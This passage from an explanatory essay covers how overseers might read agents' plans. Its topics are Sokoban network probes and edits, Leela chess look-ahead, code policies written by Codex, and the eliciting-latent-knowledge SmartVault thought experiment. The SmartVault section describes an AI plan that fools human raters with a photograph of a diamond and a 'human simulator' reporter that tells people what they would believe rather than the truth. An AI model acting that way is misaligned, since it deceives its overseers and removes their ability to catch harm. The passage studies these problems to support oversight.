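This could mean that the agents largely ignored the forecasts, or that most drafts were already good and the forecasts confirmed what the agents expected. The confidence filter makes the second explanation more likely, because it tends to select steps whose results are easy to predict. Forecasts that rarely change an agent's decision can still be useful for catching the occasional bad draft.

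The figure might also overstate the forecasts' influence, because any extra text in a prompt can change a language model's answer, as the meaningless symbols in ReasoningBank suggest. To test this, researchers could show the agent a true forecast, a false one and filler text at the same step, and compare how often each changes the draft.

In a smaller test, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent perfect forecasts, unreliable forecasts or none, and compared its actions with a teacher's. Perfect forecasts made the agent's choices more accurate and unreliable ones made them less accurate, so the forecasts' content had some effect.

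But much better forecasts did little to improve overall success. When the researchers cleared the world model's memory before every recorded episode, the share of exactly correct predictions in the science tasks fell from 52% to 21%. In the planning test, clearing the memory before every task lowered the success rate by only about one point. The researchers point out that a wrong forecast does harm only if it leads to a bad action the agent can't correct, and that the agents could still build up memory over five attempts at the same task.

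### When the policy is also a program

If a file is the agent's policy, an overseer knows that it decides the agent's moves. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026), Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, read the source code of a simulated environment and wrote a program to act in it. Codex could test and revise the program, which then ran without calling a language model.

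The programs outscored standard reinforcement learning agents without world models on 15 of 16 tasks, which included StarCraft battles, grid mazes and simulated walking. They often needed far fewer steps in the environment. In a maze where the agent has to find a key and open a door, Codex's programs reached an 80% success rate after about 1,800 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3.

They were weaker at precise physical control, and DreamerV3 did better on both two-legged walking tasks. In a separate test where Codex could learn only from recorded data, its programs averaged 59.9 on running and hopping tasks, compared with 80.6 for the best conventional method.

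Some of the rules are easy to follow. In one StarCraft battle, a program controls Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against enemies that include close-range Zealots. A Stalker retreats if the nearest visible Zealot is less than 2.8 units away. For a few steps after the Stalker shoots, this limit rises to 5.7 units. So if the nearest visible Zealot is four units away, a Stalker that fired two steps ago will retreat, while one that fired five steps ago will attack if it has a target in range. The programs won every test battle on this map, while the standard agent won 6%.

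This gives an overseer something that a readable world model doesn't. Suppose the robot's policy contains these lines:

```python
if robot == right_of_box:
    return "up"
```

The overseer can tell from the program, before the robot enters the room, that it will take the upper route every time. From the rules of the room alone, they would know only that both routes were possible. They can also check the program for every situation that might send the robot onto the red square, and change the line of code if they don't like what they find.

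The overseer still needs a world model to see where the actions lead. The retreat rule gives the Stalker's next move, but the battle also depends on what the enemies do. Since the environment's source code is available, the overseer can run it with the policy and inspect every step. The predictions were correct in these tests because the source code was the real environment. Zhang, Cui and colleagues warn that policies may be less reliable when the available model differs from the real environment.

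Codex wrote its policies as readable programs even when it had no access to the environment's source code. Access improved the average score on eight of the 16 tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. It helped much more in some tasks where Codex had only recorded data. In one simulated kitchen, programs written with access completed all four chores in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for those written without it.

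A policy written as code can still be hard to understand. For one running task, Codex fitted a statistical model to 10 recorded runs that computes each action from the current state. Anyone can calculate the model's output, but the code doesn't contain simple rules like the Stalker's. Even simple rules can include unexplained numbers. Codex lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 to stop a walking robot from falling over, and a reader would have to run the program to see why that mattered. The researchers traced several behaviours back to the code, but they didn't test whether a reader could forecast what a program would do.

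The programs also need rewriting when conditions change. The policy for the maze with the key always succeeded with the seven-by-seven-cell view it was written for, but never with a five-by-five view. Codex restored its success rate to 100% with one revision and no further practice, but the revised policy for a much larger StarCraft battle never won. An overseer can read each new version before it runs, but forecasts made from the old code may no longer apply.

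## Plans inside a Sokoban network with no built-in world model

An overseer can read the policies that Codex wrote because they are programs. Most agents instead keep their policy in neural network weights, and many have no separate world model to inspect. These agents may still have learned how their surroundings work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design.

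### A world model in the agent's choices

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Its goal can have several steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or let it choose between several such goals. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so a smaller δ means a better agent.

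Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ whose error, as Richens and colleagues state it, satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If δ is 10% and P is 50%, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth when n is 101, and within 2.4 points when n is 1,001. So an agent that can handle longer goals must have learned a more accurate model. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, the error at n = 101 can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might not have learned that the accident can happen.

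To see where the estimate comes from, suppose a door sticks and opens on only 70% of attempts. The overseer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press the green button, then try the door ten times and have it open at most r times.
- Press the red button, then try the door ten times and have it open more than r times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it does best by picking the more likely outcome, and the button it presses shows which one it picked. When r is 6, the chance of the door opening at most six times is 35%, so a perfect agent presses red. When r is 7, the chance of it opening at most seven times is 62%, so the agent presses green. From this switch, the overseer can work out that the door opens on somewhere between 65% and 74% of attempts. Asking about more attempts narrows the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little too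 early or too late, which widens the range.

Richens and colleagues tried this in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The extracted models still became more accurate as the agents got better at long goals.

The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. If one door opens 90% of the time and another 80%, it will choose the first, but it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%.

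Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also cover agents that see only part of the state, as long as the environment can be reset. But Cifuentes points out that when the agent can't see the state, these test goals require very little of it, because it can wander at random until it reaches the door and only has to know the odds that the door will open.

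An overseer could use the extracted model as a simulator with labelled states, but the model doesn't include a plan, just as a program that contains only the rules of a game doesn't include one. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. Their method uses only the agent's choices, so it doesn't show where in the network the knowledge is.

The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary Sokoban agent. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so some states are impossible to reach from others, and the agent has only one goal, so researchers can't offer it a choice between goals. Researchers have had to look inside the agent's network to find out whether it plans.

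### Arrows on the floor

The Sokoban network researchers have studied most is DRC, the agent without a built-in world model in Chung and colleagues' forecasting experiment. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent for 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels.

The network's layout mirrors the board. The playable area is eight by eight squares, and each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. On each pass, a layer updates the numbers for a square using the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, plus a rough summary of the whole board. The network also carries its numbers over from one move to the next, so it doesn't have to start each plan from scratch.

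Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network would plan square by square. They looked for two maps of the future:

- The **agent map** gives the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next enters each square.
- The **box map** gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square.

If the event won't happen again before the level ends, the label for that square is "never". In the robot's small room, the agent map at the start would look like this, with dots for "never":

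```
 upper route       lower route

 # # # # # #       # # # # # #
 # ← ← ↑ # #       # . . . # #
 # ↓ → ← . #       # ↑ → ← . #
 # . . . # #       # ← ← ↓ # #
 # # # # # #       # # # # # #
```

An overseer who could read the left-hand map would see an arrow on the red square, in the middle of the top row, before the robot moved. The box map wouldn't help, because for both routes it has the same single arrow, pointing right from the box's square.

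To test whether the network holds these maps, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes. For each square, a probe takes the 32 numbers from one layer, calculates a weighted sum for each of the five labels, and picks the label with the highest sum. It has only 160 weights, so it could hardly compute a Sokoban solution by itself. As a check, they trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's numbers. They also tried probes that also took input from a square's eight neighbours.

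Most squares are "never", so the scores that matter are those for the arrows. These are the F1 scores across the four directions, using the third layer for the agent map and the second for the box map:

| | From the network | From the board |
|---|---|---|
| Agent map, one square | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent map, with neighbours | 0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Box map, one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box map, with neighbours | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

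Adding neighbouring squares to the input helped the probes on the board much more than the probes on the network. This suggests that the network stores each arrow at its own square.

Bush and colleagues also looked for a more obvious kind of plan, a list of the next ten moves. They trained probes on all of a layer's activations to predict the agent's action a certain number of steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes trained on the board itself, so DRC doesn't seem to store a list of moves in a form that a linear probe can find. An overseer who had looked only for such a list might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

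This may help explain why DRC's activations helped Chung and colleagues' forecasters less than MuZero's plans did. The forecasters had to discover the map for themselves, while Bush and colleagues trained their probes to look for it. (The two DRC agents also differed, since the one in the forecasting experiment had trained on a tenth as many moves.)

The maps improve when the agent has more time. Bush and colleagues made DRC stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes. The probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately over those passes. DRC also solves more levels when it has to wait, and during training it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read the maps well. An overseer should therefore expect the agent's first plan to be less reliable than its plan after a pause.

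In one level, DRC first marked a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. In another, it changed a box's target. The decoded maps also contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a path.

### Why an edit is better evidence than a probe

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is in the network, not that the network uses it. Brake lights help you predict that a car will slow down, but switching them on by hand won't slow it. In the same way, a network could contain a perfect representation of its future moves that has no effect on them.

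Probes can also mislead researchers about which part of a network matters. Bush and colleagues tested a version of DRC with nine layers and one pass per move. They could read the box map in layers six, seven and eight, somewhat more accurately in eight than in six. But changing the map in layer six altered the box's route much more often than changing it in layer eight. They suspect the network holds the plan in all three layers but revises it only in layer six.

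To edit a map, they reused the probes. A probe's weights for "never" point in the direction in which a square's 32 numbers change when the agent isn't going to enter it. Adding those weights to the numbers,

new numbers = old numbers + weights for "never",

should therefore erase any arrow there. Adding the weights for "left" should draw an arrow pointing left.

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, both of which solve the puzzle. DRC normally takes the short route. They wrote "never" along the short route and drew an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if DRC then solved the level by the long route. In half of the 400 levels the choice was about the agent's own path, and in the other half it was about the path of a box. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using the weights of untrained, random probes:

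| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance can make the short route less attractive. Their success varied greatly between random probes. This comparison makes the 56% success rate for box paths less impressive.

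The results are good evidence for the fourth condition, that the agent acts on the plan an overseer can read. An overseer might use the same method to keep the robot off the red square, by writing "never" on it. But Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" edits at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether DRC would stick to a new plan after a single edit or return to the short route when it next processes the board. The box edits also failed in a fifth to almost half of the levels, depending on the layer. Either the edits were too crude or something other than the box map affects where DRC pushes the boxes.

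### How DRC builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC of the same size and found that they could read its plans without probes. They took each of the 32 numbers separately and looked at its values across the whole board. This gives 32 pictures of the board per layer, called *channels*, or 96 in total. They inspected every one by hand:

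| Type of channel | Number | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares where the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | squares that the agent will leave in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

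They call the first three types *path channels*. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover the period after that. Having both solves a problem with the maps that Bush and colleagues used, which show only the next event on each square. If the agent is going to push one box rightward across a square and later push another downward across it, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

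Because single channels have clear meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could also work out how the network builds a route. They looked at its *kernels*, the small grids of weights that determine how a square's numbers affect its neighbours' numbers on the next pass. The process has four parts, which overlap:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and mark the first few squares of possible routes, leading away from boxes and towards targets.
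2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen each route by a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extending kernels carry these back along the route that ran into the obstacle, which erases its last few squares and lets another route grow.
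4. **Choosing.** Where two routes want to push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

Suppose a box has to move four squares to the right along an open floor. The route needs a "right" mark on the box's square and on the next three. If the network starts by marking the box's square and the last square before the target, one extension from each end completes the route, whereas extending from the box alone would take three extensions.

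Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning on a large level where the network first followed a dead end. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In a further test on examples from 512 levels, removing the negative value stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 49% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

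The researchers tested how the network chooses between plans on a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down. The network marked both routes at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active. An overseer who reads the network too early could therefore see two plans without knowing which one the network will choose. If the robot in the small room had a network like this, the upper and lower routes might both appear during the first few passes.

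The competition also explains why DRC usually prefers short routes. During training, DRC lost 0.1 points for every move, but its channels don't seem to record route length. Short routes usually win because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by giving the network two partial routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven. The network chose the longer route when each was missing two squares, but the shorter one when the longer route was missing three. They call DRC a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, and argue that its goals differ slightly from what its training rewarded.

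The kernels contain part of a world model as well as a plan. The "right" kernel moves a mark one square to the right because that is where a push to the right takes the box, and the negative values at walls reflect the rule that boxes can't go through them. But the network encodes the rules only in the way it extends routes, and has no separate part that an overseer could use to predict the result of an arbitrary action.

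### How much of the network this explains

To measure how much the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that certain channels carried over from earlier passes, but let the network recalculate those channels from the current board. Erasing this information from all 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels that DRC solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference was not due only to the larger number of path channels.

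They also edited channels in 10,000 positions to try to make DRC take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | about 99% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels scored highest but are the least useful for forecasting, because they show only the move that DRC is about to make. The agent-movement channels scored lower, partly because they affect the agent's choice only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included positions where it was. The probes did worse than the channels in both comparisons. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is because a probe also uses channels that merely correlate with the plan.

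A good deal remains unexplained. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter little, but nobody knows what they do. Even the labelled channels match their descriptions only loosely. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict the channels' values from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves, the average correlation was 66% for the box-movement channels and 51% for the agent-movement channels. (They regard these as underestimates, partly because the channels also represent routes that the network later rejects.)

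DRC sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second, and then returns to the first to save steps, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when it decides to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change its route for no obvious reason. An overseer can see the new route once it has formed, but might not be able to predict it.

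Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels and extending kernels in four more DRC networks that they had trained separately, so the main findings don't depend on a single training run. They labeled the channels in these networks with an automated method, which had an F1 score of 74% against their own labels for the original network.

### Other networks and other games

Sokoban and DRC were a convenient pair to study. The game takes place on a grid, each move affects only nearby squares, and the network has a separate set of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues could therefore guess what the plan would look like and where to find it. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

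Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a few other networks that play Sokoban. One was a DRC with a single layer and nine passes per move, which solved 84.9% of new levels. Another was a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Its plans developed from block to block instead of from pass to pass. Probes read the box map best at about the tenth block and the agent map at about the sixteenth, so the ResNet may first work out where the boxes should go and then how to get the agent there. But in two of the four levels they illustrate, it hadn't found a complete solution by the tenth block. The ResNet's layers also keep the shape of the board, so it doesn't test what happens when a network's layout doesn't indicate where to look.

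Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, but found little sign of the agent map that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they found a version of the map that covers only the next 16 moves. They aren't sure whether the network stores the directions of those moves across several neighbouring squares or only which squares the agent will visit. A plan that reaches the end of the level may be less useful when ghosts can force the agent to change course.

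Researchers can miss something because they describe it in the wrong terms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody told it the rules or showed it a board, but probes could read the position of every piece from its activations. When researchers edited the position, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The first successful probes were nonlinear, which left open the possibility that they were calculating the board themselves. Linear probes worked only when researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

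The Othello results concern the present position, not a plan. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) comes closer to planning by studying language models trained to write out plans. Linear probes on the models' activations could distinguish valid actions from invalid ones, but this information concerns what the rules allow rather than what the model will do.

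There is some evidence that language models form actual plans. *Agentic Large Language Models* also recounts an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse. The model represented the rhyming word for the end of the second line in advance, and the line changed when researchers suppressed that word or inserted a different one. As with DRC, these edits show that the plan affects what the model does, but this plan covers only one line.

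*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses linear probes to look for rhyme planning in language models, with ordinary text as a control because a probe can sometimes predict a later word just because the word is common. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned from recordings of agents pursuing goals in a grid world. The recordings didn't label the agents' subgoals, but linear probes on the transformer's middle layers could identify the current subgoal about half the time.

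## A chess network that finds a winning line and plays another move

When Bush and colleagues edited the plan inside DRC, the agent usually followed the edited plan. A chess network, by contrast, often finds a winning line and then plays a different move.

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Like MuZero, the full engine uses its network to guide Monte Carlo tree search. The network's *policy head* gives each legal move a probability, and its *value head* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. To test whether the network looks ahead by itself, researchers turned off the search and let the policy head pick moves. The network still plays very well this way, with a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

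### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, were the first to find that Leela's network represents future moves. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could guess where in the network to look, as Bush and colleagues did with DRC. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

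They found three kinds of evidence:

- They replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered board. The square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) mattered much more than most others. In layer 10, the average effect of changing it was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%.
- One connection in the network often carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. Setting this single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
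- A simple probe could read the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested for look-ahead over longer lines. Probes could also read the player's third and fourth moves, but accuracy fell with each move, and the fourth was close to the limit of what they could read. Future moves affected the network's choice more in some types of puzzle than in others. For example, the connection that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate than when it did not.

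Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, and the network chose each about half the time. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, so it seems to evaluate both at once, as DRC does with competing routes. Cruz cautions that the network might be matching sophisticated patterns instead of planning.

Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that the network gets wrong, because they saw no reason to expect it to represent the winning line in those. The 92% therefore comes only from positions where the network goes on to play the winning move.

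### A move preference at every layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, since revised) examines the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues left out. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the *logit lens*, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. They ran the network up to a chosen layer, left out everything the later layers would add, and passed the result to the policy head. This gave a full set of move probabilities for each layer without training a probe.

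These early readings are real, if weak, chess players. In a tournament between them, the reading after layer 5 had a rating of 993, the one after layer 10 had 1,082, and the one after layer 13 had 1,670. The complete network had 2,268. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.)

The preferred move can change several times from layer to layer, even when the network solves the puzzle. In one position, layers 9 and 10 favoured a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The final output gave 88% probability to a knight sacrifice that forces checkmate.

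In other puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

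The filters favour difficult positions, so forgotten puzzles are less common among puzzles in general. The paper's results for a broader set of 10,000 puzzles imply that the network forgot roughly 450 of them, about one for every 20 it solved.

### Checkmate in two

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next move. The network prefers to retreat the queen to c8, which leaves Black losing by the equivalent of almost five pawns. These are the probabilities at different layers:

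| Reading | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

An overseer who read any layer from 0 to 13 would have forecast the capture, and would have been very confident at layer 12. The move the network chose had a probability below 0.2% at every layer up to layer 12.

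The value head doesn't help at this point either. For the puzzle position, it gives Black a 96% chance of losing. But it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning for the position after the capture, and a 0.3% chance for the position after the queen's retreat to c8.

In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value head likewise rates the position after the winning move above the position after the network's own choice. Before either move, it puts the player's chance of winning at only 22% on average. An overseer could try each move and run the value head on the resulting position. This would show which move is best but not which one the network will play, because the network never makes that comparison with the search off.

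### Had the look-ahead failed?

A middle layer could find the right move by luck. In the example, the queen capture already ranked first at layer 0, and early layers tend to rank captures highly whether or not they are good. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The results were similar but somewhat weaker. The square of the player's second move was again unusually important, and probes could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example, cutting the connection that carries information back from the later move reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the network's remaining preference for the capture depended heavily on looking ahead.

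To test how often finding the winning move depended on look-ahead, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and layer 13 still ranked the right move first. Cutting the connection changed the top-ranked move in 29.9% of them, while cutting all 4,095 other links in the same part of the network changed it in only 9.8%. When the researchers cut both the original connection and a second one that does a similar job, the top-ranked move changed in 44.4% of the puzzles.

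These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also flow through other paths. They are good evidence that the network computes many of the winning lines before choosing other moves. In the remaining cases, simpler heuristics, such as favoring captures, could have been enough to rank the right move first.

### Caution in the last layers

In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. In 68%, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures anything nor gives check.

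Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used the hand-written scoring rules of an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, which give separate scores for things like the safety of a player's king. If c is one of these scores and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, the layer's preference is

Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)].

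Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king's safety by 0.5 and a quiet move raises it by 0.1. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80% and the quiet move 20% has a preference of −0.38. A layer that gives them 10% and 90% has a preference of +0.04.

Across 10,000 ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that attack the opponent's king and pieces. The last few layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

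To test whether this caution causes the forgetting, they changed the numbers in layer 13 so that the network would give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the broader set of 10,000, the changed network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and missed 129 it had solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Changes in random directions helped much less.

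This makes caution a likely cause, but not a certain one. The solutions to 98% of the forgotten puzzles start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes the network favor such moves should help it solve them. Sandmann and colleagues found that this explains part of the effect, but that reducing the concern about threats worked better than this explanation would predict. They don't know how the network implements its caution, and more than a quarter of the forgotten puzzles stayed unsolved.

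The training objective doesn't seem to cause the error. Leela's policy head, like MuZero's policy prior, is trained to match the search's visit counts. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of the visits went to the winning move. The network had probably never seen these positions in training, and had learned to favor safer moves, which is usually sensible.

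They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, though they tested the causes in only one. They also cite research on language models, in which late layers sometimes replace a correct answer that was readable in earlier layers, such as when the prompt includes false examples.

### Reading later layers

The third of the four conditions fails here because the network hasn't chosen the line in its middle layers, even though that line has a clear meaning and correctly predicts a win. An overseer who uses a probe to read the player's second move in a forgotten puzzle gets the follow-up to a first move that the network won't make.

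An overseer reading layer 12 would therefore raise a false alarm if the sacrifice were the dangerous move, and would miss the danger if the queen's retreat were the dangerous one.

Reading a later layer should help in general, since the ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, but it doesn't reliably help with forgotten puzzles. At layer 13, the second to last, the winning move is still ahead in 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, or 44%. The final layer has two steps, and after the first the figure is 63%. So an overseer who waited until just before the last step would still forecast the wrong move in many of these puzzles.

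If the network always plays its top-ranked move, the overseer could learn its exact choice by waiting for the final output. Waiting takes almost no time, because the network processes a position in one quick pass. An automated monitor could check each move before allowing it to be played. But the output contains only the next move, so the overseer would get no warning of the moves after that.

An overseer could recover some of that warning by simulating the network. The rules of chess are known exactly, so errors would come mainly from wrong guesses about the opponent's replies.

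Researchers could also train a forecaster on all the layers together, as Chung and colleagues did with the internal records of their Sokoban agents. It might learn that a sacrifice favoured at layer 12 often gives way to a quiet move. Nobody seems to have tried this on Leela. It would be pointless for predicting only the next move, since running the last step gives the exact answer. It would be more useful for predicting later moves, if researchers trained it on what the network goes on to play instead of on the best line.

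A forecaster like this might also hide the abandoned lines. For this reason, Sandmann and colleagues avoided decoders trained to reproduce the final output, as that training penalises any disagreement between a middle layer and the output. An overseer may want to know about an abandoned line because the agent could return to it if something around the network changes. With Leela, switching the search back on is enough. Given enough time, the search tries the winning move, the value head evaluates the resulting position as won, and the engine plays the move that the network alone had rejected.

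## Spotting dangerous plans: the vault problem and safety proposals

In most cases so far, an overseer who could read the agent's plan would know whether to object to it. The robot's upper route crosses the red square, and anyone who sees this in a forecast can stop the robot. Some plans are harder to judge because their predicted results look fine even to a careful overseer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves.

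### A diamond on camera

An AI operates the vault's doors, sensors and other machinery. It plans its actions with a world model:

1. The world model takes in the camera's recent pictures and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People watch some of these predicted videos and rate the outcomes. Another network learns to predict their ratings.
3. A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted rating, and the AI carries them out.

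Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would rate the sequence highly.

The prediction is correct, because the camera will show a diamond. The overseer has a clear picture, an accurate model and the plan the AI chose, and the AI will follow that plan. The overseer still misses the theft, because the picture is the only part of the prediction they can read.

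Christiano and colleagues argue that the world model must in some sense represent the theft, because it could hardly predict the picture correctly without representing the photograph in front of the lens. (MuZero's model, by contrast, can leave out a vase that never affects the reward.) They call the problem of getting such facts out of a model *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Extra cameras would help, but the planner might then find plans that falsify the picture from every camera.

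### Two kinds of reporter

The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the world model's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope its answers stay truthful in harder cases.

But two very different reporters could come out of this training. A *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond inside the world model and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as its answer:

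| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a crooked photograph | edge of a photograph | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect photograph | diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

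If the training data contain only cases like the first three, both reporters get every answer right, so the data don't favor either one. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If a trick fools the labelers in one case out of 100, the human simulator will match their labels 100% of the time and the direct translator only 99%.

### Attempts to separate them

Christiano and colleagues test possible fixes with a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for any plausible case where that method could produce a human simulator. They set this high standard because they want a method that still works when AI systems understand far more than people do.

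One idea is to collect harder examples by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover. If the operator exploits flaw 9 while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, the observer sees nothing wrong, and a reporter that copies the observer will give a wrong answer in training.

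But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, would still pass. That reporter would fail when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could first teach people more science, but this might take far more computing than training the vault's AI did.

Another idea is to penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have:

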